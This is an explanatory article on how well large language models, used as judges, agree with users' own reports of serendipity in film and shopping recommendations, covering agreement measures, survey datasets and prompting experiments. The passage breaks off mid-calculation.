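# Large language models as evaluators when ground truth is unobservable: agreement with human labels and the effect of prompting

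## Judging qualities that cannot be observed directly

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to rate, label or compare items in place of a person. Most LLM judges grade the output of other AI systems, but researchers have also begun to use them to judge qualities that almost no dataset records.

A film site logs whether a user clicked on a recommended film and how many stars she gave it, but nobody records whether the film came as a welcome surprise. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user, call this quality serendipity, meaning that the item was both unexpected and useful (many papers say "relevant") to a particular user. To test a recommender for serendipity, a researcher would ideally compare its suggestions with ground truth, the correct label for every item. Tokutake,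 Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Framework for Offline Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, call this ground truth "generally unobservable" and use an LLM to label the items.

### Why clicks, ratings and surveys fall short

A click shows that the title appealed to a user, and five stars show that she liked the film. She could click on and enjoy her tenth heist film in a row, so neither signal shows that a recommendation was serendipitous. In *Engineering Serendipity through Recommendations of Items with Atypical Aspects* (2025), rankings by star rating alone correlated only very weakly with rankings by serendipity.

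Researchers have tried to measure serendipity by applying formulas to the logs, for instance by counting a film as unexpected if it is among neither the 50 most popular nor the 50 best rated. It is doubtful that such formulas track anything users feel. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) cites a 2017 test in which Li Chen and colleagues compared several such formulas with users' answers on whether an item was "a pleasant surprise". The correlations were small and mostly not statistically significant. The formulas may be at fault, but Binst and Smets add that the single question may be too crude to test them.

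Qualities that cannot be observed directly can be judged by asking users, but this is expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?*, Tokutake and Okamoto (2024) use a public dataset from the film site MovieLens with roughly ten million star ratings. Only 481 users answered the dataset's questions about serendipity, covering 2,150 recommendations.

The answers can also change when people are asked again. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), the same users gave the same items star ratings several times, and the ranking of three recommenders could change from one round to the next. People also interpret questions about serendipity differently. Binst and Smets had 27 people fill in their questionnaire and interviewed them as they did so. Two of them understood the same item in different ways. A man called some posts surprising because they were unlike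 his usual feed, and a woman called a clip surprising because it showed a dog waiting in front of a car while everybody else crossed the road, which dogs don't usually do.

A survey can only measure users' responses to what they have seen. A researcher testing a new recommender needs labels for the films it would have shown, but users never saw most of those films, so they had no response to record. An LLM judge can score these films too, which is part of its appeal for Tokutake and colleagues, but nobody can check those scores.

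### Three situations without a label

People say "there is no ground truth" about three situations that call for different evidence.

Sometimes a true answer exists but nobody recorded it. For example, asking a user at the right moment would have settled whether they had heard of a film before a site suggested it. A judge's guess about this is either right or wrong.

Only she can report, more or less reliably, whether the film *felt* like a welcome surprise. An outside rater, someone who labels items on behalf of another person or of users in general, has to infer it. Research on emotions suggests that such inferences can be poor. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, and human outsiders and LLMs then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is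 perfect. The LLMs did better than the human outsiders on most emotions, though still poorly. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similarly low figure, 0.21 on a related scale, for outsiders who read customer service chats. A judge could therefore agree closely with outside raters and still miss what the user felt.

For other questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or a comment is toxic, no single person's response is the target. Reasonable people differ, and several labels may be defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish these real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the noise that arises when a form forces people to pick one option though they find two acceptable.

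Which of these situations applies to serendipity depends on how it is defined. *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018) notes that some measures make surprise depend on the items each user already knows, while others treat it as a property of the item itself. A user knows whether a film surprised her, but film lovers may disagree about whether it is a surprising film.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

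The judge receives text and returns text. Tokutake and colleagues give it the names and categories of the last ten items in a user's history, plus the recommended item, and ask for a score from 1 to 5. This is pointwise rating, in which the judge rates one item by itself. A short prompt of this kind might read:

> A user recently watched these ten films: [titles and genres]. A recommender now suggests [title and genre]. How serendipitous, meaning both unexpected and useful, would this user find it? Answer with one number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

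In pairwise comparison the judge chooses between two items:

> A user recently watched these ten films: [titles and genres]. A recommender could suggest film A [title and genre] or film B [title and genre]. Which would this user find more serendipitous, meaning both unexpected and useful? Answer A, B or tie.

A program fills in the titles, sends the prompt and extracts the number or letter from the reply. The prompt does not include the user's reaction, so the model has to predict it from ten titles and what it learned in training about films and their audiences. The wording also leaves a lot open to interpretation. Tokutake and Okamoto's earlier prompt asked for only a yes or no and deliberately left "serendipitous" undefined, to see how the models would interpret it.

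Comparing every pair among twenty films takes 190 judgments, while scoring each film separately takes twenty. However, single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the researcher switches to another model. Pairwise judges tend to favour whichever item comes first, so a careful researcher asks about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counts a win only when both replies agree.

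Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described these trade-offs in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which made the method standard. They had six chatbots answer 80 questions, collected about 3,000 votes on which answers were better from 58 people (mostly graduate students), and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare the same answers. On the opening questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

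Zheng and colleagues argued that a model can stand in for human judges if it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. The argument is still used, although GPT-4, the model they tested, is long out of date. It suits their task because each voter could read both answers and give their own preference, without having to guess how someone else felt. Even on this task, the human labels were not entirely stable: when voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and in 34% of those cases the voters were willing to change their choice.

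### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's label equals the human one. On a five-point scale it treats a near miss like a wild one, so researchers often report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the two scores:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |j_i - h_i|$$

where $j_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$ and $h_i$ the human score. Lower is better.

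Correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by a constant difference between them. A judge that always scores one point below the human has a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports both.

These numbers mean little without a constant baseline, the result of giving every item the same answer. Tokutake and colleagues turn the survey answers in the MovieLens data into labels from 1 to 5, and nearly half of the labels are 2. Answering "2" for every film therefore gives an MAE of 0.63, and a useful judge must have a lower MAE than that.

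Accuracy is especially misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 100 users each receive one film, and 10 of them find it a welcome surprise. A judge answers yes for five of the films and is right about one:

| | User: welcome surprise | User: no surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge: no | 9 | 86 | 95 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Judge and users agree on 87 films, for an accuracy of 0.87. That sounds good until one notices that the judge missed nine of the ten surprises, and that answering no every time would score 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

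$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.87, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its five yeses at random. The judge and the human labels would both be "yes" in 0.05 × 0.10 of cases and both be "no" in 0.95 × 0.90, for a total of 0.86. Kappa is then 0.01 / 0.14, or about 0.07. A judge that always answers "no" has a kappa of exactly 0.

In Tokutake and Okamoto's study, 277 of the 2,150 survey answers counted as serendipitous under their rule. The most accurate LLM setup, GPT-3.5 with ratings and genres in the prompt, had an accuracy of 0.840, lower than the 0.871 from answering "no" every time. Its kappa works out to about 0.04, based on the reported accuracy and recall.

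Kappa depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly labels 90% of the surprises and 90% of the other films has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the films are surprises, but 0.59 if a tenth are. In extreme cases, kappa can even be negative when two raters agree on most items, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates. Kappas from datasets with different shares of positive labels are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to see the raw counts beside them.

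Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to ordered scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed in the data, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled across items. On an ordered scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

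The choice of measure changes conclusions. Of the 54 LLM judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also reached the human range on kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and found raw agreement of 79–85% but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the gap to chance correction, but this cannot fully explain it, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement were one third, as they assume. Much of the gap probably comes from how ties are handled. The raw percentage leaves out items that humans called a tie, while the kappas presumably include them. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties counted, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.49, within the new range.

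### Single items and whole systems

All of these measures can describe agreement on single items, called item-level agreement. A site needs this to decide whether to show a particular film to a particular user. A researcher who only wants to know which of several recommenders surprises users most on average needs system-level agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of the systems matches people's ranking. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that the judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

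A judge can often disagree with humans on individual items and still rank systems much as they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent LLM judges decide 4,000 chatbot comparisons that already had a human vote. Item-level agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did. Its tau of 0.89 means that it put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order. If a judge's errors fall evenly on all systems, they average out over thousands of items.

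Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not average out errors that favour particular systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the human voters did. Its tau was 0.17, which means it ranked about 21 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the voters, where coin flips would get 18. The low kappas are harder to interpret, because each comparison had only one person's vote and some of the disagreement must come from the voters' own inconsistency.

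## Comparing judges with users' own reports of serendipity

Two public datasets, one on films and one on online shopping, contain enough of users' own answers to test an LLM judge of serendipity. Tokutake and Okamoto tested judges on the film survey, and Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, tested others on both. The highest correlation with users' answers that Kang and colleagues report is 0.215, which is weak but higher than that of any older formula they tried.

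### A film survey and a shopping survey

The film dataset, Serendipity-2018, comes from GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs MovieLens. In April 2017 the group invited active users to answer questions about five films each had recently rated. GroupLens (2018) lists 2,150 responses from 481 users, covering 1,678 films. For each film, users marked eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In shortened form, the statements are:

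1. I first heard of this film through MovieLens.
2. MovieLens influenced my decision to watch it.
3. I expected to enjoy it.
4. I would not normally discover this type of film on my own.
5. It is different from the films I usually watch.
6. I was surprised that MovieLens recommended it.
7. I am glad I watched it.
8. It broadened my preferences.

None of the eight mentions serendipity. Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, designed the survey this way because a single question about such a complex idea is likely to confuse people. They asked only about films the user had already given at least 3.5 stars. Among these they picked the least popular, since people tend to hear about popular films from friends or television. The user therefore liked every film in the data, so usefulness hardly varies and the survey mostly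 tests whether a judge can tell which films were unexpected.

The users also answered from memory, and they had watched only about 60% of the films within the previous six months. Kotkov and colleagues would have preferred to ask about surprise before users watched a film and about enjoyment afterwards, but few MovieLens users kept the watch lists this required. Some users later changed their answers, and the published file contains the updated ones.

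The shopping survey does not rely on users' memory. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Taobao Serendipity Dataset* has answers from 11,383 users of Mobile Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Between December 2017 and March 2018, each user saw one recommended product, with its picture, description and price, and immediately rated it by responding to nine statements. One statement, again rated on a scale from 1 to 5, was that the product "is a pleasant surprise". The users also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about their curiosity and a short personality test. The researchers received 13,741 responses and removed incomplete, contradictory and repeated ones.

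Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly the same group of users in *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*. They could ask about serendipity directly because Chinese has an everyday word for it. The average answer was 2.66, slightly below the middle of the scale, and the answers varied widely. Unlike the film survey, this one includes plenty of recommendations that people did not want. But nobody had used the product yet, so the answers record first impressions.

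### Two labels from the same film survey

Testing a judge on the film survey requires turning eight answers into one label. Tokutake and Okamoto use a yes/no rule based on the definitions of Kotkov and colleagues. A film counts as serendipitous if it is both new (the user agreed with statement 1 or 2, answering 4 or 5) and unexpected (the user agreed with statement 4, 5 or 6). They leave out statement 3. Kotkov and colleagues had found that users were less satisfied with films they had not expected to enjoy.

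Kang and colleagues instead average three of the statements about unexpectedness. They do not name the three, but 4, 5 and 6 are the likeliest. Their label therefore seems to ignore whether the film was new to the user. Two invented responses show how far apart the labels can be:

| | Statements 1 and 2 | Statements 4, 5 and 6 | Yes/no rule | Average of 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend recommended a very unusual film | 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | No | 5.0 |
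| MovieLens suggested an unknown film of a familiar kind | 5, 4 | 4, 1, 1 | Yes | 2.0 |

So the same survey can give a film the highest possible score on one label and a "no" on the other. Results on one label are weak evidence about results on the other. Tokutake and colleagues used another label, on a five-point scale, in their 2025 experiment with four prompts.

Averaging may be the wrong choice. Binst and Smets score each scale in their questionnaire by its highest-rated item, because the items describe different ways of meeting the same condition and one is enough. By that logic, a film the user would never have found alone should not lose points because its genre is familiar.

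Users can also find a recommendation unexpected without finding it serendipitous. When Chen and colleagues compared four recommendation algorithms on Taobao, users ranked them in exactly opposite orders for unexpectedness and serendipity. The algorithm that showed everybody the most-clicked products came first for unexpectedness and last for serendipity. A shopper may find an irrelevant bestseller unexpected. This matters less for the films, because the users liked all of them, but it means that "serendipity" refers to different qualities in Kang and colleagues' two datasets.

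### Yes-or-no answers about films

Tokutake and Okamoto tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 13B. The prompt contained the last ten films the user had rated, the recommended film, and one example each of a "yes" and a "no". They tried four kinds of input: titles only, titles with star ratings, titles with genres, and titles with both.

Since always answering "no" is 87.1% accurate, the researchers also report macro F1, which gives the two labels equal weight:

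$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong "yes" answers, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of right and wrong "no" answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that always answers "no" scores 0.466.

The best judge, GPT-3.5 given titles and genres, had a macro F1 of 0.525. The best simple formula, which measures how much a film differs from those the user has already rated, scored 0.510, and random answers scored 0.413.

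Most of the gap between 0.413 for random answers and 0.525 for GPT-3.5 comes from GPT-3.5 answering "yes" less often, rather than from picking the right films. The random answers were "yes" about half the time, but only 13% of the films were serendipitous. Answering "yes" at random for 13% of the films would score about 0.50. The reported accuracy and recall imply that GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for about 380 films and was right about 64 of them, or 17%, compared with 13% for films picked at random.

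It is also hard to say whether the judge beat the formula. The formula produces a number, which needs a cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". Tokutake and Okamoto report the result for the best possible cut-off, which favours the formula because nobody could know that cut-off without the users' answers. But the judge's 0.525 is also the best of twelve combinations of model and input, all scored on the same films, so a difference of 0.015 is weak evidence that either method is better.

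The judges varied widely in how often they answered "yes". The table shows the share of "yes" answers implied by each judge's reported accuracy and recall, with macro F1 in brackets. Users answered "yes" 13% of the time.

| Model | Titles only | Titles and ratings | Titles and genres | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11% (0.502) | 33% (0.483) | 18% (0.525) | 5% (0.513) |
| Llama 2 13B | 43% (0.476) | 91% (0.195) | 10% (0.522) | 97% (0.143) |
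| GPT-4 | 93% (0.181) | 85% (0.254) | 60% (0.383) | 56% (0.397) |

GPT-4, the most capable of the three, did worst on average because it answered "yes" to nearly everything when given only titles. Adding genres reduced its "yes" answers, but it still gave them far more often than users did.

Adding star ratings to prompts that included genres raised Llama 2's "yes" answers from 10% to 97%. The ratings in the user's history were real, but the recommended film's rating was predicted, since in practice a user has not yet rated a film that a site recommends. The predictions averaged 3.98 stars, and for 79.3% of the films the prediction was above the user's average for the last ten. Tokutake and Okamoto suspect that these high ratings made the models too positive. This explanation fits Llama 2, but it fits GPT-3.5 only when the prompt had no genres, and it does not fit GPT-4, which answered "yes"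 slightly less often when given ratings.

Predicted ratings contain information about serendipity. Kotkov and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings that MovieLens predicted. Given one serendipitous film and one other film, it would rank the serendipitous one higher about 61% of the time. The comparable figure for the LLM judges, which is the average of their hit rates on "yes" films and on "no" films, was at most 56%, and Llama 2 was at chance with ratings in the prompt. The statistical model had an advantage because it learned from users' answers, whereas the judges saw two examples. Still, a high predicted rating should have made "yes" only somewhat more likely, but it led Llama 2 to answer "yes" for almost every film.

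*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) still mentions an "over-approve tendency" in LLMs and describes a recommendation judge whose prompt tells it to reject items by default.

Tokutake and Okamoto also varied the length of the history for GPT-3.5 with titles and genres. Macro F1 was 0.478 with three films, 0.494 with five, 0.525 with ten, 0.485 with twenty and 0.475 with fifty. They conclude that a history can be too short or too long. But the share of "yes" answers works out to 18% with ten films and between 32% and 39% with every other length, and the average hit rate was highest with twenty films, at 54%, compared with 53% for ten. Using ten films made the judge answer "yes" less often, for reasons nobody has explained, but there is little sign that it made the judge better at recognizing serendipity.

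The study's conclusion that good judges respond to factors "beyond human explanation" also does not hold up. The researchers inferred this after trying to predict the judges' answers from the parts of the older formula and succeeding best with the worst judges. However, their measure of success, the area under the precision-recall curve, has a chance level equal to the share of "yes" answers. The prediction scored 0.981 for the judge that answered "yes" 97% of the time and 0.072 for the one that did so 5% of the time, both close to chance.

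### Scores from 1 to 5 on both surveys

Kang and colleagues asked models for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. In the prompt, they told the model to answer as if it were the user, explained that serendipity means a pleasant surprise, and listed the last ten items in the user's history. They tried GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

They compared the judges with four formulas that other researchers had used to measure serendipity without asking anyone:

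- SOG (Serendipity-Oriented Greedy) adds up an item's relevance to the user, its difference from the user's history, its unpopularity and its contribution to the variety of the list, each with a fixed weight. Tokutake and Okamoto took their formulas from the same source.
- PURS (Personalized Unexpected Recommender System) starts with how much the user should like the item and adds a bonus for its distance from the user's usual interests.
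- DESR (Directional and Explainable Serendipity Recommendation) multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for difference and divides by their sum, so an item needs both to do well.
- SNPR (Serendipity-oriented Next POI Recommendation), which its designers made for recommending places to visit, is a weighted average of relevance and unexpectedness, with 70% of the weight on relevance.

The formulas do not produce scores from 1 to 5, so Kang and colleagues rescaled each one's output so that its lowest value became 1 and its highest became 5. This rescaling is arbitrary and affects the formulas' errors, but it leaves correlations almost unchanged, so correlation is the fairer way to compare formulas with judges.

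| Method | Shopping: correlation | Shopping: MAE | Films: correlation | Films: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.006 | 1.65 | −0.001 | 1.44 |
| SOG | 0.046 | 1.52 | 0.057 | 1.27 |
| PURS | 0.027 | 1.65 | 0.033 | 1.26 |
| DESR | 0.038 | 1.61 | 0.035 | 1.12 |
| SNPR | 0.009 | 1.60 | 0.001 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no examples | 0.072 | 1.42 | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, five examples | 0.103 | 1.40 | 0.115 | 0.97 |
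| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 0.105 | 1.33 | 0.103 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five examples | 0.120 | 1.38 | 0.083 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.108 | 1.53 | 0.109 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.121 | 1.51 | 0.146 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, five examples and extra data | 0.183 | 1.39 | 0.202 | 0.83 |
| Average of three models, with extra data | 0.202 | 1.30 | 0.215 | 0.75 |

With a zero-shot prompt, which contains no rated examples, GPT-4's scores correlated with users' own reports roughly twice as strongly as those of SOG, the best formula. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B clearly outperformed SOG on shopping but barely did so on films. Llama 2 did little better than random scores on shopping, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its weak Chinese.

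Kang and colleagues also ran Tokutake and Okamoto's prompt on Qwen2.5-14B. The resulting scores had a correlation with users' own reports of 0.041 on shopping and −0.077 on films. They attribute these results to the prompt's lack of a definition of serendipity. That may well be right, although the two prompts also differ in other ways.

Five rated examples raised the correlation in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B on films, where the MAE fell from 1.19 to 0.86 but the correlation also fell, from 0.103 to 0.083. The scores were closer to the users' scores on average but worse at showing which films were more serendipitous. The examples probably shifted the model's scores toward the part of the scale users tend to choose. Suppose users give three films a 1, a 2 and a 3, and a judge gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The judge has the order right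 but is off by two points every time. If it instead gives every film a 2, its MAE falls from 2 to 0.67, but its scores no longer distinguish between the films.

For this reason, the judges' errors should be compared with the error from guessing the same score every time. Kang and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it can be estimated for the shopping data, where Chen and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.455 for the users' answers. Giving every product the average score would therefore produce a root mean squared error (RMSE, which is like MAE but gives large misses more weight) of about 1.46. The best judge had an RMSE of 1.62, so every judge in the study did worse than a constant guess by this measure.

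#### Curiosity, popularity and several models at once

Kang and colleagues increased the correlation from 0.10 to 0.20 by giving the judge more information. On shopping, the user's score on the curiosity questionnaire helped most, raising Qwen2.5-14B's correlation from about 0.10 to 0.178. They attribute this to curious people being more willing to explore products that are unexpected and less relevant. Adding age, gender and personality traits made the judge slightly worse. On films, the judge improved when the prompt stated how popular the film was and how similar it was to the user's history.

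The gain from curiosity has limited practical use, because a shop does not normally know how its customers would answer a psychological questionnaire, and a researcher who can ask them could ask about serendipity directly. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate curiosity from the number of product categories in a user's click history, but adding this estimate to their best formulas lowered the correlation with serendipity from about 0.7 to below 0.6.

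Curiosity also describes the person, not the product. Since each Taobao user rated a single product, a judge can do well by guessing which people are easy to please or tend to tick "agree". This would not help decide which of two products would be a nicer surprise for the same customer. Kang and colleagues did not separate the ability to judge people from the ability to compare products, and they did not give the curiosity score to the older formulas.

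Using the extra data and averaging the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 gave the highest correlations, 0.202 on shopping and 0.215 on films. Averaging can help because errors that the models do not share partly cancel out.

Kang and colleagues chose these setups by trying all combinations of models and extra data and reporting the best. They don't describe testing the chosen setups on a separate set of answers. Picking the best of many results usually overstates performance a little, so the true correlations are probably somewhat lower. With 2,150 responses, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, and perhaps by more here, because most users rated several films. With 11,383 shoppers, the shift is about 0.01. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead over SOG. But averaging the models raised the correlation on films only from 0.202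 to 0.215, which is too small a gain to be sure of.

### What a correlation of 0.215 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. With a correlation of 0.215, a straight-line relationship with the judge's scores accounts for only 4.6% of the variation in users' answers.

If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the judge puts two films with different user answers in the right order 57% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Better calibration would not help much on single items. Perfectly rescaling the best shopping judge's scores would lower its RMSE from 1.62 to about 1.43, only 2% below the constant baseline of 1.46.

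Part of the problem may lie with the users' answers. If people answer somewhat at random, because they misremember a film or hesitate between a 3 and a 4, even a perfect judge cannot match them. Statisticians describe this with the reliability of the answers: the share of their variation that would come back if the same people could answer afresh under the same conditions. If the noise in the answers is unrelated to the judge's scores, and the judge's own scores are stable, then

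$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the judge would have with noise-free answers. Kang and colleagues set their models to give nearly the same output each time and averaged five runs, so the judge's side should be stable enough.

Nobody has measured the reliability of either survey. If it were 0.5, meaning that half of the variation was noise, the corrected correlation for films would be 0.215 / √0.5, or about 0.30, which would still explain only 9% of the variation. The corrected correlation would reach 0.5 only if the reliability were as low as 0.18, and a survey that noisy would be a poor standard for comparison.

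The shopping survey's results give a hint of how noisy its answers are. Chen and colleagues built formulas that multiply an estimate of surprise by users' curiosity scores and their own answers on whether the product matched their interests and came at the right time. The best formula had a correlation of 0.72 with users' answers on serendipity. Very noisy answers could not correlate this well with the formula unless the two shared some of the noise. Without shared noise, the reliability of the serendipity answers must be at least 0.72², or about 0.52, and the judge's corrected correlation on shopping would be at most 0.28. But the noise may well be shared, because each user gave all her answers in one sitting, and a shopper in a good mood may rate everything higher.

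The correction also cannot fix a label that measures the wrong thing, such as unexpectedness instead of serendipity, because it adjusts only for random noise. It raises the correlations of judges and formulas by the same factor, so it cannot change which is higher.

Researchers often estimate a questionnaire's reliability from a single survey by checking how strongly its items correlate with each other. Binst and Smets warn that this does not work for their serendipity questionnaire, because a person can meet a condition in one way but not in another. Estimating the reliability of serendipity reports may therefore require asking the same people twice.

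### Judges, formulas and newer models

Kang and colleagues argue only that LLM judges cost about as little as formulas and agree better with users. The evidence supports this for the four formulas they tested. Even without extra data, GPT-4 agreed with users better than all four did on both datasets, and the best setup's correlation with users' reports was about four times that of SOG.

However, a judge could outperform these formulas and still agree poorly with users. Chen and colleagues tested 22 formulas for surprise on Taobao. The highest correlation with users' answers on serendipity was 0.037, and most were negative. (This appears to be the test that Binst and Smets cite as dating from 2017.) The formulas were somewhat better at predicting whether a product was unexpected, with correlations of up to 0.13. The better ones reached correlations of 0.5 or more with serendipity only when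 the researchers multiplied them by the users' own answers on relevance. Without a survey, a researcher would have to predict relevance too, as SOG and the other combined formulas attempt to do.

Researchers still propose formulas without asking users. In *SPADE*, Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) tested a new formula on five datasets that don't record whether anyone felt surprised.

Chen and colleagues tested whether formulas for serendipity rank whole recommenders in the same order as users do. Several formulas that included users' answers about relevance did so for the four algorithms tested. Kang and colleagues do not run this test on LLM judges.

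All the models in these two studies are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones on either dataset. Newer models know more about films and products, and may follow a definition more closely. But the prompts contain very little information, and a stronger model still cannot recover a reason for surprise that isn't reflected in them. For Taobao, the judge is mainly given product categories, whereas the user saw a picture and a price and knew what she had been looking for that day.

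The nearest recent evidence comes from a different task, predicting users' satisfaction with AI research assistants that tailor their reports to each user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four LLM judges on this task, giving them the same context as the user, including her papers, and six rated examples. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, and none of the judges did better than the two-thirds accuracy they would have reached by always answering "liked".

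## An experiment with four prompts on serendipity ratings

Tokutake and colleagues tested whether a better prompt brings an LLM judge's ratings closer to users' own reports of serendipity. They tried four prompts on the MovieLens film survey, then used the best one to compare six recommenders on data that contains no such reports. The best prompt cut the judge's average error by more than 40%, but giving every film the same score would have produced an even smaller error.

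### Four prompts with ten examples each

All four prompts gave the judge the same ten-film history and the recommended film, and they differed in how they asked for the score:

1. The bare request asks for a serendipity score from 1 to 5 and does not explain the numbers.
2. The scale prompt adds a description of the five scores.
3. The chain-of-thought prompt keeps that description and makes the judge score the film's relevance, then its unexpectedness, and only then its serendipity.
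4. The least-to-most prompt asks for the same three scores in three separate calls, and a program copies each reply into the next prompt. It therefore takes three replies per film.

All four prompts are few-shot, with ten rated examples, two for each score, so the experiment cannot show what the examples contribute. The examples may even have made the ratings less accurate. Four of the ten had a score of 4 or 5, compared with only about a tenth of the films in the survey, so a judge that inferred from the examples how common each score is would rate films too high.

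The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024 and long since superseded.

Tokutake and colleagues gave each film a label from 1 to 5 by averaging the user's answers to the survey's six serendipity questions and rounding the result. These are presumably statements 1 to 6, which Kotkov and colleagues used to define novelty and unexpectedness. Unlike the others, statement 3, "I expected to enjoy this movie", indicates less surprise when the user agrees with it. Tokutake and colleagues do not say whether they reversed its score, and doing so can change a label. Suppose a friend recommended a very unusual film, and the user strongly expected to enjoy it. The user answers 1 to the two statements about novelty and 5 to the other four. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4, so the film is labeled serendipitous. With statement 3 reversed, the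 average is 3.0 and the film is neutral.

### Results for the two judges

Tokutake and colleagues report the mean absolute error (MAE) and a three-class accuracy. To calculate the accuracy, they sort scores into negative (1 or 2), neutral (3) and positive (4 or 5), and count how often the judge's and user's scores fall in the same class.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: MAE | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | Llama: MAE | Llama: accuracy |
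|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 1.473 | 20.8% | 2.265 | 27.5% |
| Scale described | 1.159 | 30.7% | 1.731 | 13.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.847 | 47.0% | 1.117 | 34.0% |
| Least-to-most | 1.014 | 40.9% | 1.356 | 35.3% |

Chain-of-thought prompting did best in three of the four columns. Llama's accuracy was slightly higher with least-to-most prompting, but the difference is 26 films out of 2,150, which could easily be chance.

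For GPT-4o-mini, describing the scale lowered the MAE from 1.473 to 1.159, and adding the reasoning steps lowered it further to 0.847. Tokutake and colleagues credit the stepwise prompts with the improvement, but half of it came from describing the scale. Splitting the steps into separate calls raised the error and tripled the number of calls.

Llama's first two rows look odd because describing the scale reduced the error but halved the accuracy. Llama's MAE of 2.265 with the bare request is only possible if it gave some films a 5, and in practice it must have given a great many 5s. A judge that gave a random third of the films a 1 and the rest a 5 would have an MAE of 2.22 and an accuracy of 27.7%, close to Llama's figures. With the scale prompt, Llama's figures are close to those of a judge that gave every film a 4. If that is roughly what happened, describing the scale moved Llama from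 extreme scores to uniformly high ones, which are closer on average but almost never in the right class.

### Guessing the same score every time

The published label counts make it possible to calculate how well a judge would do without looking at the films at all. There are 321 films labelled 1, 1,022 labelled 2, 586 labelled 3, 208 labelled 4 and 13 labelled 5. Answering 2 every time gives

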